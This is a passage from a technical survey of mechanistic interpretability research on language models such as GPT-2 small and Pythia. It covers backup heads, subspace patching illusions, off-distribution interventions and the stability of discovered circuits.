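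With the three name movers as $S$, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. For the best score computed on the intact model, the figure was 67%. It was only 40% when $S$ was another set of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on the amount of damage. Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs. This took away a further 0.90 of the logit difference, compared with 0.27 for random heads, which is good evidence that the selected heads carry out the repair.

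The indirect object circuit is a favourable test, however, because Wang and colleagues had chosen its eight backup heads by measuring their direct effect after ablating the same three name movers. Across 12 tests on four kinds of head, the rank correlation between growth and measured repair averaged only 0.12.

Chen and colleagues classify edges without needing a primary set. They run an existing search once with noising and once with denoising, then label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between runs but were no more faithful. In the indirect object circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates joined heads with different functions.

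These labels depend on where each search stops. An ADDER edge that one search narrowly fails to select gets the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits about equal in size. Both searches miss a fully dormant backup. Conditional co-ablation can find it if the researcher knows which heads to remove first, and JuntaLearner can find it if the backup and the primary head fall in the same set.

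### Is a dormant backup part of the circuit?

Wang and colleagues included the backups because they wanted the circuit to be complete. By their definition, a complete circuit $C$ responds to damage as the whole model $N$ does. For every subset $K$ of the circuit's heads,

$$\big| m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K) \big|$$

should be small. A circuit without backups fails this test, because removing its name movers destroys its performance while the model carries on. Their full circuit does better but still isn't complete. Removing random subsets or whole types of head gave small differences, but a search for the worst subsets found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference.

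Completeness matters to anyone who wants to remove a behaviour or predict the effect of editing a model. Rushing and Nanda report that the backups also copy names in other text, and that they start doing so in indirect object prompts when given the residual stream that the name movers read. They may simply be name movers that stay inactive when an earlier head has already copied the name.

The case for leaving dormant heads out of a circuit is that they contribute nothing to the answer on an ordinary prompt, just as Billy's rock did not break the bottle. A circuit that includes them describes how the model would respond to damage that does not occur in normal use. Ablation can also push the model off-distribution, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be an accidental result of this. Layer normalisation restores part of the lost logit by rescaling, but it would be odd to call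 this rescaling a backup circuit.

The argument for leaving backup heads out of a circuit is stronger when the goal is to explain a particular answer, but they have to be included to predict the effects of interventions. A circuit diagram can serve both purposes if it marks dormant heads separately and labels them with the ablation that activates them. In GPT-2 small, not all eight backup heads are dormant, despite their name, so fewer than eight need this marking.

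### Whether subspaces avoid the problem

Intervening on a subspace instead of a single head avoids some of the redundancy. If only one inhibition head's output is edited, the other three are left intact and can compensate for the change. Replacing a subspace of the residual stream after layer 8 that contains all four heads' signals changes those signals together, so the heads can't compensate for one another.

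Components in later layers can still substitute for what a patch removes. If a subspace patch removes "Mary" from the output of the layer-9 name movers, a head in layer 10 can still attend to the original "Mary" and copy it again. Mueller suggests that this makes methods using learned projections in a single layer vulnerable to preemption. McGrath and colleagues left open whether later layers also rebuild missing features or only make up for the lost logits.

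The residual stream carries information around any patched part, however small. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the size of an interaction depends on how much the patched part changes between the two prompts, how much everything that bypasses it changes, and how nonlinear the later layers are. A patch along one direction changes less than a patch of a whole head, so its interaction may be smaller. But there are far more directions than heads, so there are many more combinations to test. A layer can also contain dormant directions, which a subspace patch may activate.

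## When a subspace intervention succeeds for the wrong reason

A patch along a single direction can change a model's answer as predicted without showing how the model normally reaches it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show that such a patch can work by switching on a dormant direction, which has no role on ordinary prompts. They call this an interpretability illusion. The risk is greatest with methods that search for directions by optimisation, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), because they accept any direction that produces the right answer.

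### Two directions that work only together

With $a$ and $a'$ again for the activations on the original and donor prompts, patching along a single direction $v$ of length 1 gives

$$a^{*} = a + (v^\top a' - v^\top a)\, v .$$

This can change the answer only if the two prompts differ along $v$ and movement along $v$ can affect later layers. A direction that the model really uses meets both conditions. But $v$ can also be the sum of two perpendicular directions that meet one condition each:

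- A disconnected direction, $d$, varies with the input, but nothing later in the model responds to it.
- A dormant direction, $q$, could change the output, but it has the same value on every ordinary prompt.

Patching along either one alone does nothing. If $v = (d + q)/\sqrt{2}$, however, the patch becomes

$$a^{*} = a + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top (a' - a)\,(d + q).$$

The difference between the prompts' activations along $d$ determines the size of the patch, which moves the activation along both $d$ and $q$. Only the movement along $q$ affects later layers. If $\alpha$ is the angle between $v$ and $d$, this movement is proportional to $\cos\alpha \sin\alpha$, so the effect is strongest at 45 degrees, where $v$ has equal shares of $d$ and $q$.

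Makelov and his co-authors illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It multiplies the input $x$ by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, then combines these with the weights (0, 2, 1):

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x .$$

The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. Suppose we patch from input 3 into input 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden states are (3, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1), which differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along $v$. The patch therefore adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$ and gives the hidden state (2, 1, 1). The output is 2 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 3, the same as for input 3.

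| What we patch | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| First unit | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| First and second units together | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |

The patch along (1, 1, 0) leaves the third unit, the only one that normally carries the input, at 1. It also sets the second unit to 1, a value that no input produces. Patching the whole plane spanned by the first and second units, as in the last row, can expose the problem. This plane contains the direction (1, 1, 0), but patching all of it has no effect because the dormant second unit then gets its real donor value, 0.

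### The illusion in GPT-2 small

An MLP layer has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix maps their activations to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space therefore cannot affect later computation.

Makelov and colleagues studied the layer 8 MLP at the final "to" of the indirect object prompts. This MLP lies between the inhibition heads and the name movers, and is not part of Wang and colleagues' circuit. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search its neurons for one direction that carries the position of the repeated name, and did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. They then tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that the search had not used.

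The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. At 100% the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name tends to have the higher logit. The inert part of a direction is the part that later weights map to zero.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
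| The same without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The inert part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching all of MLP 8 made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference, but most of this effect disappeared without the inert part. The inert part had a length of 0.65 and the rest 0.75, close to the equal shares the theory predicts. The inert part also distinguished ABBA from BABA prompts much better than the rest did. The match with the toy network is approximate, since the rest still had some effect on its own.

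Using a subspace with more dimensions didn't solve the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of MLP 8 removed 62% of the logit difference. When the researchers split each of its directions into an inert and an active part and patched all the parts separately, the figure fell to 17%. The same procedure in the residual stream changed the result only from 190% to 200%.

The test is less exact in the residual stream, where no direction is inert for every later head, so the researchers counted a direction as active if it could affect the queries of the three name movers. These active directions span 192 of the 768 dimensions. The learned direction had 91% of its length in this subspace, compared with about 50% for a random direction. It was also similar (cosine 0.78) to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. On ordinary prompts, only the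 inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the learned direction for the two name orders. So the components that write to and read from this direction are the ones that earlier patching experiments had identified. MLP 8, by contrast, wrote a strong position signal only after the patch.

Another control experiment suggests that the direction in MLP 8 depends little on what the layer learned. The researchers made a copy of the layer with random weights, scaled to produce outputs of normal size, and ran DAS on the copy's neurons. They left the real layer in place and added to its output only the change that the patch caused in the copy. Patching along the resulting direction removed more of the logit difference than patching along the original one.

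They expect to find similar directions in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The layer's neurons receive the information whether or not the layer uses it, and its output matrix can write in almost any direction. They acknowledge that MLP 8 might instead contain two real position signals that normally cancel out, in which case the patch would change only one of them. They consider this unlikely, partly because such exact cancellation would have to occur in many layers.

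The illusion also affects claims about where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family, the researchers could patch one direction in an MLP layer to change where the model placed the Eiffel Tower. The effect again disappeared without the direction's inert part. They then studied ROME, a method that rewrites a fact through a small change to one MLP layer's output matrix. Other researchers had found that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, its edits were nearly equivalent to interventions on a single direction that relied on an inert part. An edit can therefore succeed even if the layer did not store the fact. This is not a flaw in the edit, since its purpose is to change the model.

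### The reply from the developers of DAS

Several developers of DAS disputed both the label "illusion" and the evidence for it. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) begin with the toy network. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sound one, since the third unit carries the input. But the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so this direction also has an inert part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along only its active part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), keeps just 20% of the effect. In the example above, the output would rise from 1 to 1.4 instead of 3. The test that exposed the direction in MLP 8 would therefore also reject a correct explanation.

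The 20% depends on leaving the active part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note in a footnote that the original experiments rescaled this part to length 1, and that doing so would make the loss larger. In this network, rescaling removes the loss, because the patch then adds (0, 0.8, 0.4) and the output is 3. But the illusory direction also gives 3 after rescaling, because its active part points the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the sound one. Neither version of the test identifies the illusion here, because the output is a single number and every direction that affects it has the same active part. The test can distinguish more in GPT-2, where an MLP layer's output has 768 dimensions.

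Their general point doesn't depend on this arithmetic. Nothing prevents the activations from real inputs from varying along directions that later layers ignore. So a direction that follows a variable's natural variation will usually have an inert part, even if the model uses the variable. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in MLP 8 are common, but regard them as a fact about the geometry of representations and a discovery about the network.

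Wu and colleagues also argue that the practical cases result from how the researchers trained and scored their directions. The direction in MLP 8 changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They had seen about 85% in other work with DAS. The logit difference can fall by half without changing any answer, for instance if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. When they repeated the search at several places in each layer, 70% of answers changed as predicted for the residual stream after layer 8, 48% for that layer's attention output and 4% for its MLP neurons. A researcher who scored directions by the share of answers changed would have correctly concluded that attention heads supply the position.

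Their criticism of the factual experiments is stronger. The researchers had learned each direction from a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. A direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair of prompts may have no effect on other facts. It also supports only the trivial hypothesis that the model will return the donor's answer.

The objection that few answers changed is weaker. Makelov and colleagues had already pointed out that several heads normally carry the position signal, so one component may matter even if it can't change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. No single head in layer 8 could change any answers, not even inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10, which together changed fewer than 20%. Ranked by the share of answers changed, MLP 8 would come above the inhibition heads.

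### What the disagreement is about

The two groups found nearly the same results for indirect objects, and both accept the direction in the residual stream. They disagree about what a successful intervention is evidence of. Wu and colleagues hold that if swapping a direction has the effect a causal model predicts, the network has the model's causal structure, whether or not it normally relies on that structure. Makelov and colleagues want an explanation to describe the route that information takes on ordinary prompts.

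The two groups also disagree about whether heads and MLP layers are the right units. The toy network's hidden layer can be described with three rotated coordinates. One is the illusory direction (1, 1, 0), which now carries the input to the output, while one of the others is disconnected and the other is dormant. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one correct abstraction. Makelov and colleagues had already described this rotation, but they note that the equivalent step in GPT-2 would mix the neurons of MLP 8 with the outputs of attention heads. They prefer to keep heads and MLP layers separate because the two seem to do different kinds of work.

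The patch is good evidence that changing a direction in MLP 8 can influence the answer, but poor evidence that GPT-2 normally sends the position through that layer. The main reasons to doubt this are that patching the whole layer did not reduce the logit difference and that random weights worked just as well. An inert part would not by itself be enough reason for doubt.

### Interventions that push activations off-distribution

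The illusion is one case of a more general problem. A subspace patch combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and the model may never produce that combination. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) gives an example. Suppose that natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the origin. The paper proves that, with enough patches, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates.

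They also found such off-distribution activations in practice, with differences of means, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and a variant of DAS. Many of them may be harmless. The computation continues as before if the change lies in directions that the next weight matrix maps to zero, or if later layers depend only on the sign of a value and the patch changes only its size. But whether a change is harmless depends on the claim, because a patch may leave the output unchanged and still alter an intermediate layer that the claim is about.

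The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, which are parts of the model that are inactive on natural inputs and become active under the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct one with three neurons, which read a four-dimensional activation $h$:

$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \quad n_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The network outputs A if the neurons' sum is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. To change the output from B to A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

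| Activation | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, changed to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, changed to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention works both times, but in the first case it works only through the third neuron, which is inactive on every natural input. Someone who looked only at the answers would not notice this.

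An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a number representing the context to the network. The first intervention gives A as intended when this number is below 0.75, but it gives C when the number is between 0.75 and 1. Without the intervention, no context in that range would produce C. Since nobody can test every context, a side effect like this may go unnoticed.

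They suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest natural activation for the intended class, or to a point between such activations if that is nearer. In the example this point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the answer returns to B. They take this as confirmation that the effect depended on leaving the natural distribution. But this point is the average of the two natural A activations, and the network doesn't classify it as A. The correction would also undo the second intervention, which used a neuron that is active on natural inputs. So if an intervention fails after this correction, that does not prove it originally used a hidden pathway.

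They also trained the DAS variant with a penalty that draws each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a small synthetic network, the penalty improved results on classes that the search had not used. However, it reduces both harmless and harmful departures from natural activations, and they had no general way to tell them apart.

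### Planting hidden pathways to test the tests

In an ordinary model, it is hard to tell whether a test for hidden pathways works, because nobody knows which successful interventions used one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (September 2026) solve this by adding hidden pathways of their own. They study GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she".

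In each experiment they add 24 units that read the input of an MLP layer somewhere after the point of intervention. A unit with direction $u$ computes

$$\text{ReLU}(u^\top x - b),$$

where $x$ is the layer's normalised input and $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u^\top x$ on any prompt in the study. The unit is therefore inactive on all these prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention pushes $u^\top x$ past the threshold, the unit becomes active and can change the answer. To find out whether a successful intervention relied on the planted units, Liu and Chen switch them off and check whether the answer changes back.

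The planted pathways come in four kinds. Some units write directly to the output, some drive one existing neuron, and some drive 64. The fourth kind spreads its effect over 128 neurons but keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination of their values is unusual. The study includes about 1.4 million interventions.

#### Distance from natural activations

An obvious test is to measure how far the altered activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen compared pairs of successful interventions, one that relied on a planted pathway and one that did not, and counted how often the first was further from natural activations, where guessing would give 50%. On the pronoun task, the first was further in only 21 to 46% of pairs in every model, whether they measured distance to the nearest natural activation or distance from the local plane of natural activations. Neither measure exceeded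 62% on any task.

On the pronoun task, the interventions that succeeded for the wrong reason tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than the genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. The difference probably depends on how sensitive they made the planted units, so natural hidden pathways might behave differently. The result still shows that an activation can look ordinary where the experimenter changes it and have unusual effects later in the model.

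#### Clamping later neurons

Their own test looks at those later effects. For each possible answer, they record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token on natural prompts with that answer. After an intervention, they run the model again and force every neuron to stay within the range for the answer that the intervention produced. If $m$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $m_c$ the logit difference with the neurons clamped, the score is

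$$\frac{\max\{0,\ \operatorname{sign}(m)\,(m - m_c)\}}{\text{median natural } |m|} .$$

A score above 1 means unusual activity contributed more to the answer than the entire logit difference on a typical natural prompt. Changes that later layers don't use get a score of 0.

For the three kinds of pathway that push neurons outside their natural range, the score ranked the misleading success above the genuine one 82 to 100% of the time. These cases are easy because clamping does almost the same thing as switching the planted units off. The fourth kind is a better test of the method's general performance, and the figure there was 39 to 70% in the three larger models. Moving each layer's activity towards nearby natural patterns before clamping raised it to 73–85% in most cases, but it was still 48% for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B and 57% in GPT-2 small. No test in the study reliably detects pathways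 that use normal neuron values in unusual combinations.

#### How often DAS used the planted pathways

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the first three kinds of pathway, DAS often found those pathways. The table shows the share of its successes in which planted units supplied more than half of the logit difference.

| Model | Pronouns | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
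| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

The tasks may differ in GPT-2 small because the model's own signal for agreement is strong, so a shortcut would have improved the search's results less. Liu and Chen also ran a restricted form of DAS that excluded the direction ordinary DAS had found and the 32 directions along which natural activations vary most. On the pronoun task it still succeeded on 8 to 26% of examples, and planted pathways dominated 76 to 100% of those successes. A search that cannot reach the real signal may therefore still appear to have found it.

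Penalising unusual activity in later layers helped ordinary DAS. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from almost all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, which succeeded less often and still relied mainly on planted pathways in at least 92% of its successes.

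#### Models without planted pathways

Planted pathways show that DAS can be misled, but they don't show how often this happens. Liu and Chen therefore also tested the four unmodified models, adding indirect object identification for three of them. For whole-activation patches, differences of means and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes had a score above 1. When the restricted search in Pythia-6.9B excluded only the direction from ordinary DAS and one of the main directions of natural variation, it succeeded 2,232 times, never with a score above 1. The restricted search also had no successes with a score above 1 in GPT-2 small or Pythia-1.4B.

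Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four of the main directions excluded, about 30% of the restricted search's successes on subject–verb agreement scored above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155). The counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 on pronouns, and there were none on indirect objects. All the cases came from interventions at the final token in layer 20, where only 2 of 808 successes with ordinary DAS scored above 1. In these cases, the intervention pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because there was no planted pathway to confirm the cause. Clamping can also exaggerate how much an answer depends on unusual activity if later layers react to the clamping itself.

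The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only one kind of hidden pathway, the kind that pushes neurons outside their natural range. In models with planted pathways, 80 to 94% of the misleading successes scored above 1 when the pathway did this, but at most 2.6% did when it kept neurons within that range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, and in the two largest models it covers only every second layer.

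The low rates also don't contradict the result for MLP 8. Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had found a sound direction. In MLP 8, the unusual step is the layer's output, which lies roughly along the direction that the name movers normally read. Later neurons might therefore stay within their natural ranges, in which case clamping them would reveal nothing.

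### Checks to run

If the aim is only to control a model's output, it may be enough to test the intervention on new prompts and in new contexts. A claim about how the model normally works needs more evidence:

1. Search the residual stream, between the components that should write the information and those that should read it. If the search has to take place inside a head or an MLP layer, patch the whole component as well. Be suspicious if one direction has a large effect and the whole component has none.
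2. Separate the direction into its inert and active parts. Patch along the active part alone, rescaled to length 1, then patch both parts as a plane. A large drop in either test is a reason to doubt the direction, while an inert part alone is not.
3. Measure which components write along the direction on ordinary prompts and which ones read it. This is the best protection against mistaking a possible route for one the model uses.
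4. Repeat the search on a copy of the layer with random weights. If it works as well there, the result says little about what the layer has learned.
5. Learn the direction from many pairs of prompts and, as with any circuit, test it on new ones. Report both the change in logit difference and the share of answers that change, since either can mislead alone.
6. Compare the activity of later layers with natural runs that give the same answer, and clamp whatever falls outside the usual range. Plant a known pathway in a copy of the model to find out what this test can detect.
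7. Try the same intervention in contexts unrelated to the task, where side effects may appear that the original prompts do not reveal.

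## Whether the circuit found is the only one

A search for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small could return more than one circuit, though researchers often speak of "the" circuit. The model may use different circuits for different prompts. A search may return different circuits when researchers rerun it on new prompts of the same kind. Several circuits may also pass the same tests on the same prompts. These three cases are easy to confuse because in each a researcher ends up with two circuits that share few edges.

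### Different prompts, different circuits

Franco and colleagues used ACC++, which traces the signals behind each head's attention, to find a separate circuit for every prompt. Their indirect object prompts used both name orders and 15 wordings. They described each circuit as a set of pairs, each consisting of an edge and the singular direction that carries its signal. They compared circuits using Jaccard similarity, the number of pairs two circuits share divided by the number of distinct pairs across both, and then grouped similar circuits.

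In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts, and wording made no clear difference within either group. In Pythia-160M, the circuits fell into a larger number of small groups based on the wording of the prompts.

To find the difference in GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues took a typical circuit from each group and combined the signals reaching each head's query. Many heads received similar signals in both orders. But for name mover 9.9, the combined signals had negative cosine similarity, even though they arrived at the same token, the final "to". In BABA prompts, a signal for second items leads the head to the right name, as in the trace about Jack and Kelly. In ABBA prompts, the right name comes first, so the head depends on other signals, whose automatic descriptions mention only parallel or repeated structure.

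Franco and colleagues treat these as two mechanisms, but opposed signals could also be two values of one variable, so the negative similarity isn't by itself evidence of a second mechanism. Merullo and colleagues had already steered head 9.9 away from either name along a single direction. Still, the circuits for the two orders must also differ in some way other than sign, because the prompts were grouped only by which edges and directions occur, and a change of sign alone would not have split them into two groups.

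Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. The same heads took part in all four languages, but many of the signals were specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixing the most. The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated with the languages' syntactic distance (0.83) and with how distantly they are related (0.88), and the correlations were similar in Gemma 2 2B. These correlations are weak evidence on their own because four languages make only six pairs, and the pairs aren't independent, since each language appears in three of them.

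### Whether the differences matter

Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one group would work on prompts from another. Rai, Geva and Yao ran such tests in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, for example by using three people instead of two or a passive sentence instead of an active one. For each variant they found a circuit with EAP-IG, keeping the top 5% of edges, and measured its faithfulness on the other variants. They counted a transfer as failed only if faithfulness dropped by more than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts.

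A comparison across three models covered 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. For indirect objects, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. Faithfulness dropped most clearly in a task where the model has to recall which object is in which box. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for the first object mentioned had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that object and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

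The 86 one-way transfers are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than the 7 complete failures, because a harder variant may need everything an easier one needs and more, in which case its circuit will work on both. Overlap between the circuits predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, though it was lower (0.45) for the complete failures.

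A high faithfulness score does not show whether a circuit combines several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this in Llama 3.1 8B by finding a circuit for a mixture of equal numbers of addition problems and prompts about boxes. The circuit for addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for boxes alone had 0.12 on addition. But the circuit for the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the separate circuits. It shared 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both.

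Their remedy is to sort the prompts before looking for circuits. They record which edges EAP-IG scores as important on each prompt, cluster the prompts by these records, and find one circuit per cluster. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the clusters separated the two variants well, although they had set the number of clusters to match the number of variants. The resulting circuits clearly divided the prompts between them in four of the seven pairs, while a random split of the prompts produced a visible division in two pairs. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split.

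Makou and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Each of their prompts contained five random words, a sixth, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model had to supply the sixth. The prompts differed only in how common the words were in the training data. They ran ACDC on prompts from four frequency bands and on a mixture, three times each, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same band, by a statistically reliable 0.013 to 0.032 in Jaccard similarity.

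When the edges found for only one band were added to the edges shared by all bands, the average gain on other bands was 81 to 97% as large as the gain on that band. This suggests that those edges do little that is specific to the band's words. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered practically all of the full circuits' accuracy. Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference between bands phantom specialisation.

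To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. The circuits for the two cues had a similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated runs on the same cue. The edges specific to one cue did not help with the other.

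The results are compatible because the three groups varied different things and counted different units:

| Work | What varied | Units compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | Name order, wording, language | Edges with singular directions | Shared heads, different signals |
| Rai and colleagues | Syntax, difficulty, position, type of word | Edges between components | Transfer often fails in one direction |
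| Makou and colleagues | Frequency of words | Edges between components | Different edges, nearly full transfer |

The two studies have similar findings where their tasks are similar. All nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions, and Makou and colleagues' copying circuits mostly did too. Changing word frequency doesn't change the procedure a task requires, but changing name order or difficulty may.

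Makou and colleagues could have missed differences of the kind found at head 9.9, because their circuits record that one component feeds another, but not which signal it sends or at which token. They also swapped the whole residual stream at the final token between bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time. This doesn't show that the model computed the answer in the same way for each band, because the swaps were most effective in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer.

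### New prompts, same task

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. If $S(e, x, x')$ is the effect of patching edge $e$ on prompt $x$ with contrast prompt $x'$, a search tries to find the edges with the largest average effect over all prompts of the kind under study,

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\big[ S(e, x, x') \big],$$

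but it has only the average over the prompts in its dataset. The selection step then turns each average into a yes or a no, which can magnify small errors.

Suppose that 100 edges are far above the threshold and another 100 lie exactly on it, so that each of these borderline edges has an even chance of selection in any run. Each run then returns about 150 edges. Two runs on the same model with separate samples share all 100 strong edges and about 25 of the borderline ones. Together they return about 175 distinct edges, of which about 125 are shared, so their Jaccard similarity is about 0.71.

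Méloux and colleagues measured this instability for edge attribution patching and EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were indirect objects, subject–verb agreement and greater-than. They resampled the prompts in each dataset with replacement 100 times and ran the whole search on each sample. They also used new datasets and paraphrased prompts, replaced the contrast prompts with random noise of different strengths, and varied settings such as whether to combine scores by mean or median.

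The circuits changed substantially under nearly all of these variations. Estimating the effects of edges from gradients was only part of the cause. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also measured the exact effect of every edge on every prompt. These exact effects varied widely from prompt to prompt, and the gradient estimates varied even more. When they changed several settings at once on the greater-than task, no method reliably gave more consistent circuits than the others. They recommend routinely resampling the prompts and reporting how much the circuit changes.

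In Makou and colleagues' repeated runs on Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of edges recurred in all three runs on the same frequency band, although each circuit did as well on the other runs' test prompts as on its own. They then ranked the edges by a separate estimate, from EAP-IG. Edges found in only one condition typically ranked at or below the cut-off for a circuit of that size, while edges found in every condition ranked well above it. One would expect this if most of the variation came from borderline edges, as in the example. Keeping the edges found in most runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

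Another approach is to build consistency into the search. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, propose spectral circuit analysis, which uses paraphrases instead of contrast prompts. For each of 100 examples, they write five paraphrases and average the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights $\theta$:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{j=1}^{5} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_{i,j}; \theta) .$$

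Within each layer, they stack the 100 averaged gradients for the attention heads into one matrix and those for the MLP weights into another. They then use singular value decomposition to find the leading directions, which account for 95% of each matrix's squared size. A head's score is a measure of how consistently the examples' gradients point the same way in its layer, multiplied by the head's share of the leading directions. They expect the task to determine these directions and the effects of wording to be scattered over the rest.

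On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method identified important heads about as well as edge attribution patching and EAP-IG. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, its top ten heads all belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit, as do EAP-IG's. These results show that the method ranks heads well, but they don't measure how much the ranking changes with new paraphrases, which the method was designed to limit.

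Averaging can also hide real differences. Franco and colleagues found that Pythia-160M's circuits depend on wording, so the variation that Zhang and colleagues treat as noise may include changes in mechanism. Comparing how similar circuits are across wordings with how similar they are across repeated runs on one wording would help separate noise from changes in mechanism. A transfer test would then show whether the differences between wordings matter.

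### Several circuits that pass the same tests

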